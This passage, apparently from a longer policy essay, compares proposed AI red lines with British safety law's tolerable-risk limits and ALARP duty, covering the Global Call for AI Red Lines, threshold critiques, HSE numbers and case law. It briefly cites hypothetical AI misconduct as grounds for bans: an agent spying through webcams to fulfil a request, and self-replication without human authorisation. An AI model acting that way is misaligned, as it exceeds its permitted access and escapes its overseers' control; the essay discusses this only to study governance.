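# Tolerable risk, the duty to reduce it, and red lines for AI

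## What is an AI red line, and why might it make everything short of it look acceptable?

An AI red line prohibits some use, behaviour or capability of AI, whatever the benefits of crossing the line. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to arms control and international humanitarian law. States agreed to ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines outright because they judged the dangers too great to manage. Governments, companies and campaigners have since proposed AI red lines on subjects from nuclear command to the protection of children.

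If red lines forbid only the worst conduct, people may come to treat anything milder as acceptable. A similar problem arises in nuclear power and offshore oil and gas, where British safety law pairs a limit on risk with a legal duty to keep reducing risk below that limit. Some researchers see this as a model for AI.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A ban on a use restricts what people may do with AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids public social scoring, the rating of people on their conduct, although plenty of software could do it. Other bans apply to the system's own behaviour. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and eight co-authors give the example that an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams, even if that would help it carry out a legitimate request. A ban on a capability rules out any system that is able to do the thing at all. The Global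 Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in 2025, proposes that nobody be allowed to develop or deploy an AI system capable of replicating itself without explicit human authorisation.

These categories overlap in practice. The Global Call lists self-replication as a behaviour, and every kind of ban can apply to a single subject. The law can forbid people from making child sexual abuse material with AI, and developers can train a system to refuse requests for it. Experts who met in London in December 2025 wanted publicly deployed systems to be unable to produce it, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a record of the meeting.

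The distinction matters most for enforcement, because a tester can check for a capability before a model is released, but authorities can act against a forbidden use only after someone has misbehaved or been harmed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that those jurisdictions mostly regulate uses, while the international debate about red lines centres on capabilities.

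Red lines also differ from the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, though people often use the terms interchangeably. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company may still develop or deploy a model that reaches such a threshold once it has added safeguards, whereas a red line in the strict sense applies regardless of safeguards.

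### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call is the best-known campaign for international prohibitions. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign and launched it during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

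The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list of red lines and leaves definitions to scientists and diplomats. It reports that the same six subjects came up at each of its workshops: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI systems; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026).

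### The ceiling-as-floor critique

A red line sets a ceiling, the worst that anyone may do. The ceiling-as-floor critique is that people come to treat this limit as the whole standard, so anything short of it looks acceptable. Writers on AI rarely state the objection in this general form. They usually make narrower complaints, mostly about one law or one kind of threshold. These complaints amount to three claims that may each need a separate answer: people read what is not forbidden as approved, developers stop improving once they are under the line, and regulators watch only the line.

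#### What the rules do not forbid, people read as approved

European campaigners against facial recognition have come closest to making this claim. The AI Act bans police, in principle, from using live facial recognition on the public, but with wide exceptions. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argued from the outset that the Act could become "a blueprint for how to conduct" biometric mass surveillance, as it recalls in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*. Its later guide for activists, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), warns that the exceptions "may pave the way to legitimise the use of these systems".

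EDRi notes that before the Act, no EU country had explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public. A law that bans a practice with exceptions must list the exceptions, and police can then cite them as permission. This complaint is easier to prove than the general claim that a red line makes everything short of it look acceptable, because the permission is in the text. It is also narrower, because it doesn't cover practices that the law leaves out.

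A prohibition can also displace stricter existing rules. In 2022 the legal scholar Lilian Edwards analysed the draft AI Act for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and concluded that an EU-wide ban on facial recognition might reduce people's existing protection under national and data-protection law. According to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation*, this was because the Act aimed for one uniform rule across the Union (maximum harmonisation) but left gaps in what it covered. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies' own, looser risk tolerances are similarly displacing the thresholds that safety-critical and defence systems have had to meet since the Cold War, and that this speeds up military adoption.

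The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act state that a system outside the Act's prohibitions may still be unlawful on other grounds, a point that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* highlights. The guidelines cannot settle whether police forces and the public will regard such a system as acceptable because the Act does not prohibit it.

Company red lines raise the same issue without a legal framework. In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to drop bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons from its $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to support national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", Scientific American reported. That promise has the structure that worries critics, because it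 makes a few exceptions and allows everything else. But it is weak evidence that red lines made the remaining work look acceptable, since Anthropic may well have wanted to do that work anyway.

#### Developers stop improving once they are under the line

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who favour thresholds, come closest to making this claim in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They observe that under the simplest kind of threshold, a company may choose any safety measures that bring the risk below the threshold before it proceeds. Such a rule doesn't reward the company for reducing the risk further. They also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates of risk. A developer that did so could meet the threshold on paper while changing very little.

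Competition could make this worse. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that when one company adopts weaker trigger points for its safeguards, its rivals face pressure to do the same. They propose a common minimum that every company must meet but may exceed. (One of them works at CeSIA, so the proposal is connected to the Global Call.) The minimum would limit how far companies could weaken their trigger points, but it would not by itself give them a reason to stay above it. Competitive pressure would presumably still push stricter companies down towards it.

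*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues the opposite: explicit thresholds can encourage rigorous evaluation, because developers have to demonstrate that their models are safe. Companies might even compete to produce the most convincing demonstration. Both arguments are based on incentives rather than a record of what AI developers have done after meeting a fixed limit, which is a large part of the reason for looking at industries with a longer history.

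#### Regulators watch only the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity, such as the computing power used in training, with a set value, and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. This concentration of scrutiny is often deliberate, since sparing everyone else lowers the cost of compliance. But thresholds "center what can be measured", even where nobody can fully measure the underlying risk, so a regulator that follows the threshold will spend its time on the measurable part.

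*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers about AI systems doing AI research. They were divided on whether red lines would help. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. It is hard to test whether a system has crossed a vague line such as "no autonomous self-improvement". A score on a particular benchmark is easy to test for but may not capture the danger. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, including one who said, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines".

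Supporters of red lines sometimes invite this criticism. Participants at the London meeting recommended that a primary role of regulators be to measure whether AI companies keep to the limits in their own safety policies. An agency that did only this would hold companies only to limits they had set. The participants also called for compulsory monitoring after release and independent audits, so they did not intend regulators to have such a narrow role, but an agency short of staff could easily end up doing only the first task.

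### An older version from the laws of war

The fullest statement of the first claim predates the AI debate. In 1994 the lawyers Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand published *The Legitimation of Violence*, a critical history of the laws of war with a companion article on the 1991 Gulf War. They thought these laws had done more to facilitate violence than to restrain it, while most lawyers regarded them as an imperfect restraint on armies. Jochnick and Normand argued that the states that wrote the rules took care not to give up anything of real military value, and made the rules they did adopt subject to broad exceptions for military necessity. In their view, the rules therefore prevented little, but provided a way to treat anything not prohibited as lawful and so shield it from moral and political criticism.

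The parallel with AI is fairly close, because the idea of a red line comes partly from the same body of law. It suggests two warning signs: the parties who must obey a prohibition also write it, and it forbids only what they had no wish to do. But not every prohibition works this way. The ban on chemical weapons forbade weapons that armies had used, and the Global Call notes that inspectors have since overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

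The laws of war also impose a duty on attackers who stay within the line. Since 1977, a protocol to the Geneva Conventions has required them to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, even when the target is lawful. But no inspectorate checks those precautions in advance, and Jochnick and Normand still made their complaint 17 years later. A duty that applies below a red line probably needs somebody to enforce it if it is to answer their critique.

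### The proponents' reply

Advocates of red lines answer that they never offered them as a complete standard. Russell and his co-authors write that red lines "are not intended to be exhaustive" and pair them with continuous monitoring, built-in safeguards and safety cases (documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, calls them "not a complete solution" but "a crucial minimum baseline". The Global Call describes them as the lowest common denominator that rival states could agree on. On this view, a red line is a minimum within a wider system of risk management, and the rest of the system deals with whatever falls short of the line.

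The essay would also require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line, and it concedes that the makers of current language models "probably" cannot do so. If that is right, a developer under a strict behavioural red line would have plenty of work to do before it could become complacent.

The reply fairly describes what the advocates intend, but the critique is about effects, and a minimum can become the norm whatever they intend. The reply also depends on the wider system existing. If the prohibition is binding and everything below it is voluntary, the voluntary measures are the obvious place for a company under pressure to save money. Even the Global Call says that red lines will prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue", which comes close to calling everything they don't prohibit safe.

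### British safety law as a test

British safety law makes the proponents' wider system a legal obligation. It sets a limit above which a risk is intolerable in any ordinary circumstances. Below the limit, operators must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues trace this arrangement to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, so regulators and operators have had about half a century to find out whether it works. If operators settled just under the limit anyway, or inspectors checked little besides the limit, the proponents' reply would look weak even where the law requires further reduction. Otherwise, the critique would apply only to red lines without such a duty.

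The test has limits. British experience can show much about how operators and inspectors behave, but less about how the public interprets a prohibition. The British limit is also an amount of risk, whereas an AI red line usually names something that must not happen. To compare the two, we need to ask how likely the forbidden thing is, and we need some terms for doing so.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine or a reactor core. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The same tank poses a small risk in a guarded compound and a large one beside a school. Jackson and colleagues apply the distinction to AI: a model's capabilities are a source of risk, and harm follows only when they meet people willing to misuse them and targets that are vulnerable. Anterola and colleagues express this for cyberattacks as a multiplication:

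expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, give an expected harm of $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 4%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, and the model accounts for $40 million of it. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model, because restricted access exposes the world to less harm than a public service does, and freely downloadable models can expose it to more. The risk changes at each step, although the hazard stays the same.

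Safety engineers usually state likelihood as the chance that something happens in one year of operation. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Someone who lived for 40 years beside a plant exactly at that level would have about a one in 250 chance of dying because of it. The unit of time matters as much as the number. American aviation rules set a far smaller figure, one in a billion, for failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely, but they count it per hour of flight. At that rate, an aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year would have about a three in a million chance of such a failure each year.

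The dutyholder is the organisation that controls a hazardous activity and is legally responsible for its risks, such as the company that runs a nuclear plant. For AI, who the dutyholder is depends on the kind of red line. A ban on a use falls on whoever deploys or operates the system, while a ban on a behaviour or capability falls on the developer, who may not know how customers are using the model.

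## How does the British framework divide risks into three regions?

The British framework began with nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk workers and the public should tolerate. He thought risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion, but people had too little information to form one. This attitude was new, because many experts regarded industrial risk as a matter for themselves, and some openly said that discussing it would only provoke objections.

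HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Michael Barnes QC then examined the document closely at the inquiry into another proposed station, at Hinkley Point in Somerset, and HSE published a revised edition in 1992. By then HSE was already applying the approach to other major industrial hazards. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to everything the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act covers, from chemical works to pop concerts.

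### Three tests and a triangle

In the 1992 edition, HSE described three tests for industrial risks. A regulator must refuse a risk if it is too great or its outcome is unacceptable. If the risk is very small, or the operator has made it so, no further precaution is necessary. Any risk in between must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), taking into account the benefits of running it and the cost of reducing it further. HSE thought people apply much the same tests in daily life, when they ignore the chance of lightning but look before they cross a road.

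The wording of the test allows a regulator to refuse an activity because of what could happen, not only because of how likely it is. Most AI red lines work the same way.

HSE draws the scheme as an inverted triangle, in which risk increases with height. The intolerable region, which HSE also calls "unacceptable", is at the top. HSE would rule out an activity in this region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can change it enough to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

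The tolerable region is in the middle. People may run these risks for benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods or electricity, but the operator must assess the risk properly and choose its precautions accordingly. It must also keep the remaining risk ALARP and review the risk periodically in case new knowledge or techniques allow a further reduction. The higher the risk is in the triangle, the more effort is required. An operator just below the limit of tolerability must keep spending on safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed, while near the bottom of the region it may not be worth spending anything.

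Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to those that people regard as trivial in their own lives. In 1992 HSE wrote that such risks "need not claim attention". Under the stricter 2001 text, operators must still take any further measure that is reasonably practicable, however low the risk, although HSE would not usually press them to do so.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors how to use the regions at major chemical sites. Inspectors first checked that a site followed relevant good practice (established safety measures). If the remaining risk to any individual was intolerable, the operator had to reduce it almost regardless of cost. If the risk was tolerable, the operator had to make a specific case that it was ALARP, with more detail for higher risks. If the risk was broadly acceptable, the operator could rely on up-to-date codes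 and standards.

HSE chose this combination because simpler rules had obvious faults. A fixed limit for everyone protects individuals equally, but regulators who rely on it alone tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that problem but sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would, for example, force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. HSE applies the fixed limit at the top of the triangle, the weighing of costs in the rest, and good technical practice throughout.

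### Why "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable"

HSE distinguishes accepting a risk, which means being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is", from tolerating it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to secure a benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, while continuing to review it and reduce it where possible. In 2001, HSE added that society can tolerate a risk that some of its members would never agree to.

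HSE explained that for radioactive materials, asbestos and other especially dangerous substances, the regulator sets a level of exposure that is just tolerable and that nobody may exceed. The law then requires employers to do better than that limit, "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable". This requirement comes close to directly answering the ceiling-as-floor critique.

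The rules for hazardous chemicals that HSE described in 2001 show why the second step matters. Regulators normally set a "maximum exposure limit" for substances that had serious effects on health and no identifiable safe level. They set it at a level that was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. The limit alone would presumably have required little of employers whose work made exposure easier to control, but the regulations also required every employer to reduce exposure as far below the limit as was reasonably practicable.

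Operators and newspapers can still take "tolerable" to mean "fine", despite HSE's definition. If HSE's distinction changes behaviour, it is probably because tolerable risks come with a legal duty to reduce them.

### The numbers and the comparisons behind them

HSE has set general numerical boundaries only for risks of death. It describes the numbers as guidelines to be applied with common sense, not as rigid benchmarks.

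| Criterion | Chance per year | Comparison behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of tolerability for workers | 1 in 1,000 | The most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepts |
| Limit of tolerability for the public, from one large plant | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average chance of dying in a road accident |
| Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 | What a new station can broadly achieve |
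| Top of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in 1 million | About the chance of electrocution at home |
| Limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | The risk that ministers judged just tolerable at Canvey Island |

HSE based its limit for workers, about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, on the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced a higher risk. The limit still allows a high risk, since someone who worked at it for 40 years would have about a 1 in 25 chance of dying because of the job. The limit for members of the public is ten times lower, about 1 in 10,000 a year, because they have no choice about running the risk and some of them are especially susceptible to harm.

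At the other end, HSE compared a risk of 1 in a million with the chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra risk of 1 in a million would raise that chance by 0.01 per cent.

Three examples show how the regions work. Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries about a 1 in 100 chance of death each year. A job with that risk would be far inside the intolerable region, although HSE doesn't apply the framework to people who climb for pleasure. Construction workers had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of a fatal accident each year in the late 1990s, which is in the tolerable region. Lightning kills about 1 person in 19 million each year, so an industrial risk of that size would be broadly acceptable.

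Most work falls in the tolerable region. HSE's accident figures for the five years to 2001 cover sectors from mining to services, and the average risk in every sector was at most a ninth of the workers' limit. No sector's average was below 1 in a million, so even service workers, at about 1 in 333,000, were in the region where a risk must be ALARP.

HSE conceded that its limits "rarely bite", because it had derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most British industries do much better. An inspector who enforced only the limits would have had very little to do, so most of the pressure to improve safety had to come from the duty to reduce risks below them.

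However, sector averages can hide small groups at much higher risk. Barnes suggested that the average worker at a nuclear plant should face no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of death a year. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depends on which workers are counted. An operator could lower it by including more office staff, without making anyone safer. HSE instead recommended the figure as a check for managers.

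### The tighter benchmark for new nuclear plants

Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public. HSE took this as his condition for approving a new station at Hinkley Point, and refused to apply it to every industrial plant. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations.

The benchmark for new plants reflects the fact that technology improves. Once a regulator is confident that designers can do much better than the limit, it can expect this of all new plants without closing the old ones. Operators of older reactors must justify continuing to run them and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable, and the cost of those improvements may eventually lead them to shut down. The benchmark thus tightens the standard over time, unlike a fixed prohibition. The duty to reduce risk still applied below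 it. HSE estimated that most people living near a station built to its principles would face a risk of about 1 in a million, well below the benchmark, although a handful might be slightly above it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over nuclear safety from HSE, has its own numerical targets.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A plant could meet every limit on individual risk and still be capable of killing hundreds of people in one accident, so HSE has a separate criterion for societal risk. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

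The figure comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames whose dangers HSE had surveyed in detail. Parliament discussed the findings, and after safety improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The link between that judgement and the criterion is rather loose, because in 1992 HSE gave 1 in 5,000 as the yearly chance of a Canvey accident that could cause more than 1,500 casualties, but in 2001 it attached the same frequency to 50 deaths. HSE also warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

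For larger accidents, HSE's guidance on chemical sites assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. With 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths as the starting point, this gives:

highest tolerable frequency per year of an accident killing N or more people = 0.01 ÷ N

The risk of an accident that kills 500 or more people would be intolerable above 1 in 50,000 a year. For an accident that kills 5,000 or more, the limit would be 1 in 500,000 a year.

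Under the same guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the risk was purely societal. It asked operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and hoped for larger improvements when old plant was replaced. Below the limit, the duty to reduce risk was therefore partly voluntary for rare accidents with many victims, which are also what most worries campaigners for AI red lines.

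Nuclear power raised a further difficulty, because any one of many reactors could have the accident. In 1992 HSE estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely as Canvey Island to kill some hundreds of people. That implies a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year for each reactor. In 1988 HSE had proposed limiting a whole programme of reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it thought such a limit difficult or impossible to specify, since nobody knew how risky future designs would be and companies would propose stations one at a time. It preferred to limit the risk from each plant. But the total risk can keep growing even if each plant meets its limit, and HSE left the decision about the total to a broad judgement of costs and benefits.

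What HSE calls societal concern includes political reaction and loss of trust in the institutions that are supposed to protect people, as well as deaths. Concern tends to be greatest where people find the threat hard to judge, where it falls on children or other vulnerable groups, or where some people bear the risk while others benefit. It can move an activity up the triangle even if the individual risk is very low. In the late 1990s, for example, domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some of the deaths occurred because landlords had avoided paying for simple safety checks, and the tenants were often young. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

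### Exceptions, hazards without numbers, and bans

The limit of tolerability has exceptions. Emergency services may briefly enter the intolerable region to save life, and HSE accepts that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace. Some dangers are also too widespread for a ban to remove, such as the asbestos that workers still have to strip from old buildings before demolition. These exceptions are sensible, but the more general provision for "exceptional reasons" could cover a great deal. The British limit is therefore softer than a red line in the strict sense, and it is open to the same kind of complaint that digital-rights campaigners make about the exceptions in the AI Act.

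Many hazards have no reliable numerical estimate of risk. In 1993 HSE assessed crowd safety at Pinner Fair, a street fair in north-west London that attracts about 50,000 people a year. Its staff watched the rides being set up and taken down, compared the arrangements with codes of practice, and considered the views of residents and the police. They ranked each risk on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", and the local authority, emergency services and showmen then agreed on improvements.

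HSE applies the precautionary principle where the uncertainty is more serious. It does this if there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and nobody can assess the possible outcomes confidently enough for an ordinary risk assessment. The reason might be that the hazard resembles something known to be dangerous, or that there is a sound theory of how it would cause harm. HSE then constructs credible scenarios, which may include the worst possible case, and regulates as if they would happen. For example, it would apply the strict controls appropriate for a chemical that causes cancer to one that only may.

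In some cases HSE disregards likelihood and considers only the consequences. It also looks for designs that are inherently safe. It would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions cooling water turning to steam could speed up the nuclear reaction until it ran out of control. Refusing to license a reactor design on these grounds resembles setting a red line on an AI capability.

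Software was an early example of a technology that engineers could not fully prove reliable, because a complex program has too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all. In 1992 HSE therefore held that nobody could justifiably claim a failure rate lower than about 1 in 10,000 demands for a computer-based safety system. Designers of modern British reactors had to back up the computer with a simpler, hardwired system that could shut the reactor down.

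Outright bans are rare. HSE considers one if no control measure would reliably work, or if no measure would allay society's concerns. Regulations have banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, since 1967, because it passes easily from solid to vapour and exposure is very difficult to control. An older rule prohibits certain lead glazes in pottery. The law also bars workers under 18 from some jobs in lead smelting and battery manufacture, mainly on ethical grounds.

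HSE said bans are rare because technology can now control most risks, and because stricter rules or licensing can often reassure the public. But it kept the bans on naphthylamine and lead glazes partly because industry had good alternatives. Potters had adopted safer glazes before the law required them. Critics of the laws of war complain that states prohibit only what they can do without, and these two bans are not strong evidence against that view.

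### Who decides what is tolerable?

All of these numbers rest on comparison and judgement. HSE looked at the level of risk that people in dangerous jobs already put up with and treated it as the most that anyone should. But those workers may have had little choice of job, and a risk can be common without being justified.

HSE listed several related objections in 2001. Critics said that a risk assessment may ignore people outside the group it covers, that officials use assessments arbitrarily to justify decisions, and that a single number leaves out matters such as trust. HSE agreed that assessments involve assumptions about values and that people who don't share those assumptions may reject the result, citing the controversy over a plan to dispose of the Brent Spar oil platform in the ocean. But it thought many of the criticisms were based on a misunderstanding of how regulators use assessments,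 and said that assessments should inform decisions and not dictate them.

HSE's more persuasive reply is that experts should not make the decision alone. In 1992 it wrote that the final judgement also belongs to "the people who have to bear the risks", who are entitled to the best technical advice. It left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its dangers. It had also published the comments it received on the 1988 document, and more than 150 responses informed the 2001 text. This gives people an indirect say, but a family living beside a plant cannot veto it, and consultation cannot show that 1 in 10,000 is the right number.

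A 2025 review of nuclear regulation recommended that the British government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In March 2026 ministers told Parliament that an independent expert panel would examine how regulators and the nuclear industry interpret the framework. The government promised to keep safety standards in line with international norms but to apply them proportionately, including in relation to cost. The panel was due to report by June, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

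## What does the duty below the limit require, and who must prove it was met?

The numerical limits on risk are regulatory policy, but the duty to reduce risk further below them is set by an Act of Parliament. Under section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards anyone else the business might endanger, such as the neighbours of a chemical works. An employer that fails in either duty commits a crime, even if nobody is harmed.

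The Act doesn't use the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", but regulators apply the same tests to that phrase as to the Act's own wording. The Act also doesn't divide risks into three regions. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors that ONR reissued in October 2025, treats the legal duty and the regions separately. A risk can be intolerable even when it is as low as reasonably practicable, and an operator well below the limit can still be breaking the law if it has neglected something it could reasonably have done.

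This duty is behind HSE's 1992 statement that employers are "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable". In the same paragraph (34), HSE gave a reason why a fixed exposure limit could not be enough. A regulator may have to base the limit on what inspectors can measure accurately, and an employer may be able to reduce exposure further. Critics of AI thresholds make much the same point about measurement, but HSE concluded that it should keep the limit and add a duty.

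In principle, the duty to keep reducing risk that is already below the limit answers the claim that companies stop improving once they meet it. How much the duty achieves in practice depends on what counts as reasonably practicable and on who must prove the duty was met.

### The accused must prove there was nothing more to do

In most criminal trials the prosecution has to prove its whole case. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes an exception for duties that depend on what is practicable or reasonably practicable. The accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done".

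The prosecution must still identify a real risk. According to a later UK Supreme Court summary, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in 2008 that the Act is not concerned with "trivial or fanciful" risks and does not aim to remove every danger. But the risk need not have led to an accident, because a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough.

In February 1975 an MP asked the government to change section 40 and put the burden of proof back on the prosecution in criminal cases. Harold Walker, answering for the Department of Employment, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because the duty required them to (Hansard, 18 February 1975). An employer that had done this would have its evidence ready, but one that had never looked for further measures would have little to say in its defence.

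Under section 40, a company whose risk is just below the limit must explain why it did not reduce the risk further, whereas under a simple prohibition the authorities must show that somebody crossed the limit. It is sensible to ask this of the company because it knows its own plant, the alternatives it rejected and what they would have cost.

The rule may matter more before a trial than during one. Lord Dyson, one of the Supreme Court judges, thought the burden of proof would decide few compensation claims under an older statute with a similar rule. But an operator that may one day have to prove its case has a strong reason to record its decisions. ONR notes that no law explicitly requires a document showing that risks are ALARP, but it expects written evidence, and a court would ask for it.

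### From the coal mines to gross disproportion

"Reasonably practicable" was a common phrase in safety law well before 1974, and the older cases still influence how lawyers understand it, according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*. The most important is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a claim brought by a widow. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they proved that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the failure, according to the case summary CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017).

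Lord Justice Asquith compared the test to a pair of scales, on which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. (*Edwards v National Coal Board*, another case summary, reproduces his words.) The owner must therefore take a precaution even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have, and HSE follows the same idea when it demands more effort near the limit.

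In Marshall v Gotham (1954), the House of Lords held that the duty did not require a mine owner to prop every roof. A roof had fallen and killed a worker because of slickenside, an unusual geological condition that nobody could detect beforehand. Lord Reid thought an employer must take any practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. Here the danger was very rare, and props would have been expensive, given only partial protection and created a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that weighing risk against sacrifice could by itself settle what the duty required.

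### The European challenge of 2007

The European Commission thought the British duty was too weak. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", without mentioning what is reasonably practicable. Its preamble adds that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. Britain and Ireland had asked for that qualification during the negotiations, but the other governments refused.

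In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission argued that an employer should answer for any harm at work unless the cause was exceptional or unforeseeable, even if the employer had not been negligent. The British government defended its law as strict, because any employer that fails to ensure safety is automatically liable to prosecution and its only defence is to show gross disproportion. The courts ignore the employer's finances when they apply this test. The government also argued that prosecution deters employers more than compensation claims do, because employers can insure against those claims.

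The court dismissed the case. It held that the directive does not require liability without fault. It also considered whether the British wording weakened the duty itself, and found that the Commission, which accepted that no workplace could be free of risk, had not explained what an absolute duty would consist of. The court therefore decided only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, and did not endorse the British test.

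Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity". Trade unions thought its effect was clear. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007) reported that the ruling let financial considerations limit the duty to ensure safety, and that the European Trade Union Confederation feared for workers' rights. The unions were right that cost limits what British law requires, but how much protection this leaves depends largely on how gross the disproportion must be.

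### Lord Mance's criticism in Baker v Quantum

In Baker v Quantum (2011), a senior British judge questioned whether the disproportion needs to be gross. The case concerned knitting industry workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had lost some of their hearing. They relied partly on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal had held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was at least substantially disproportionate to the risk.

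UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reported that the Supreme Court ruled for the employers by three to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, called the requirement of substantial disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In his view, an employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

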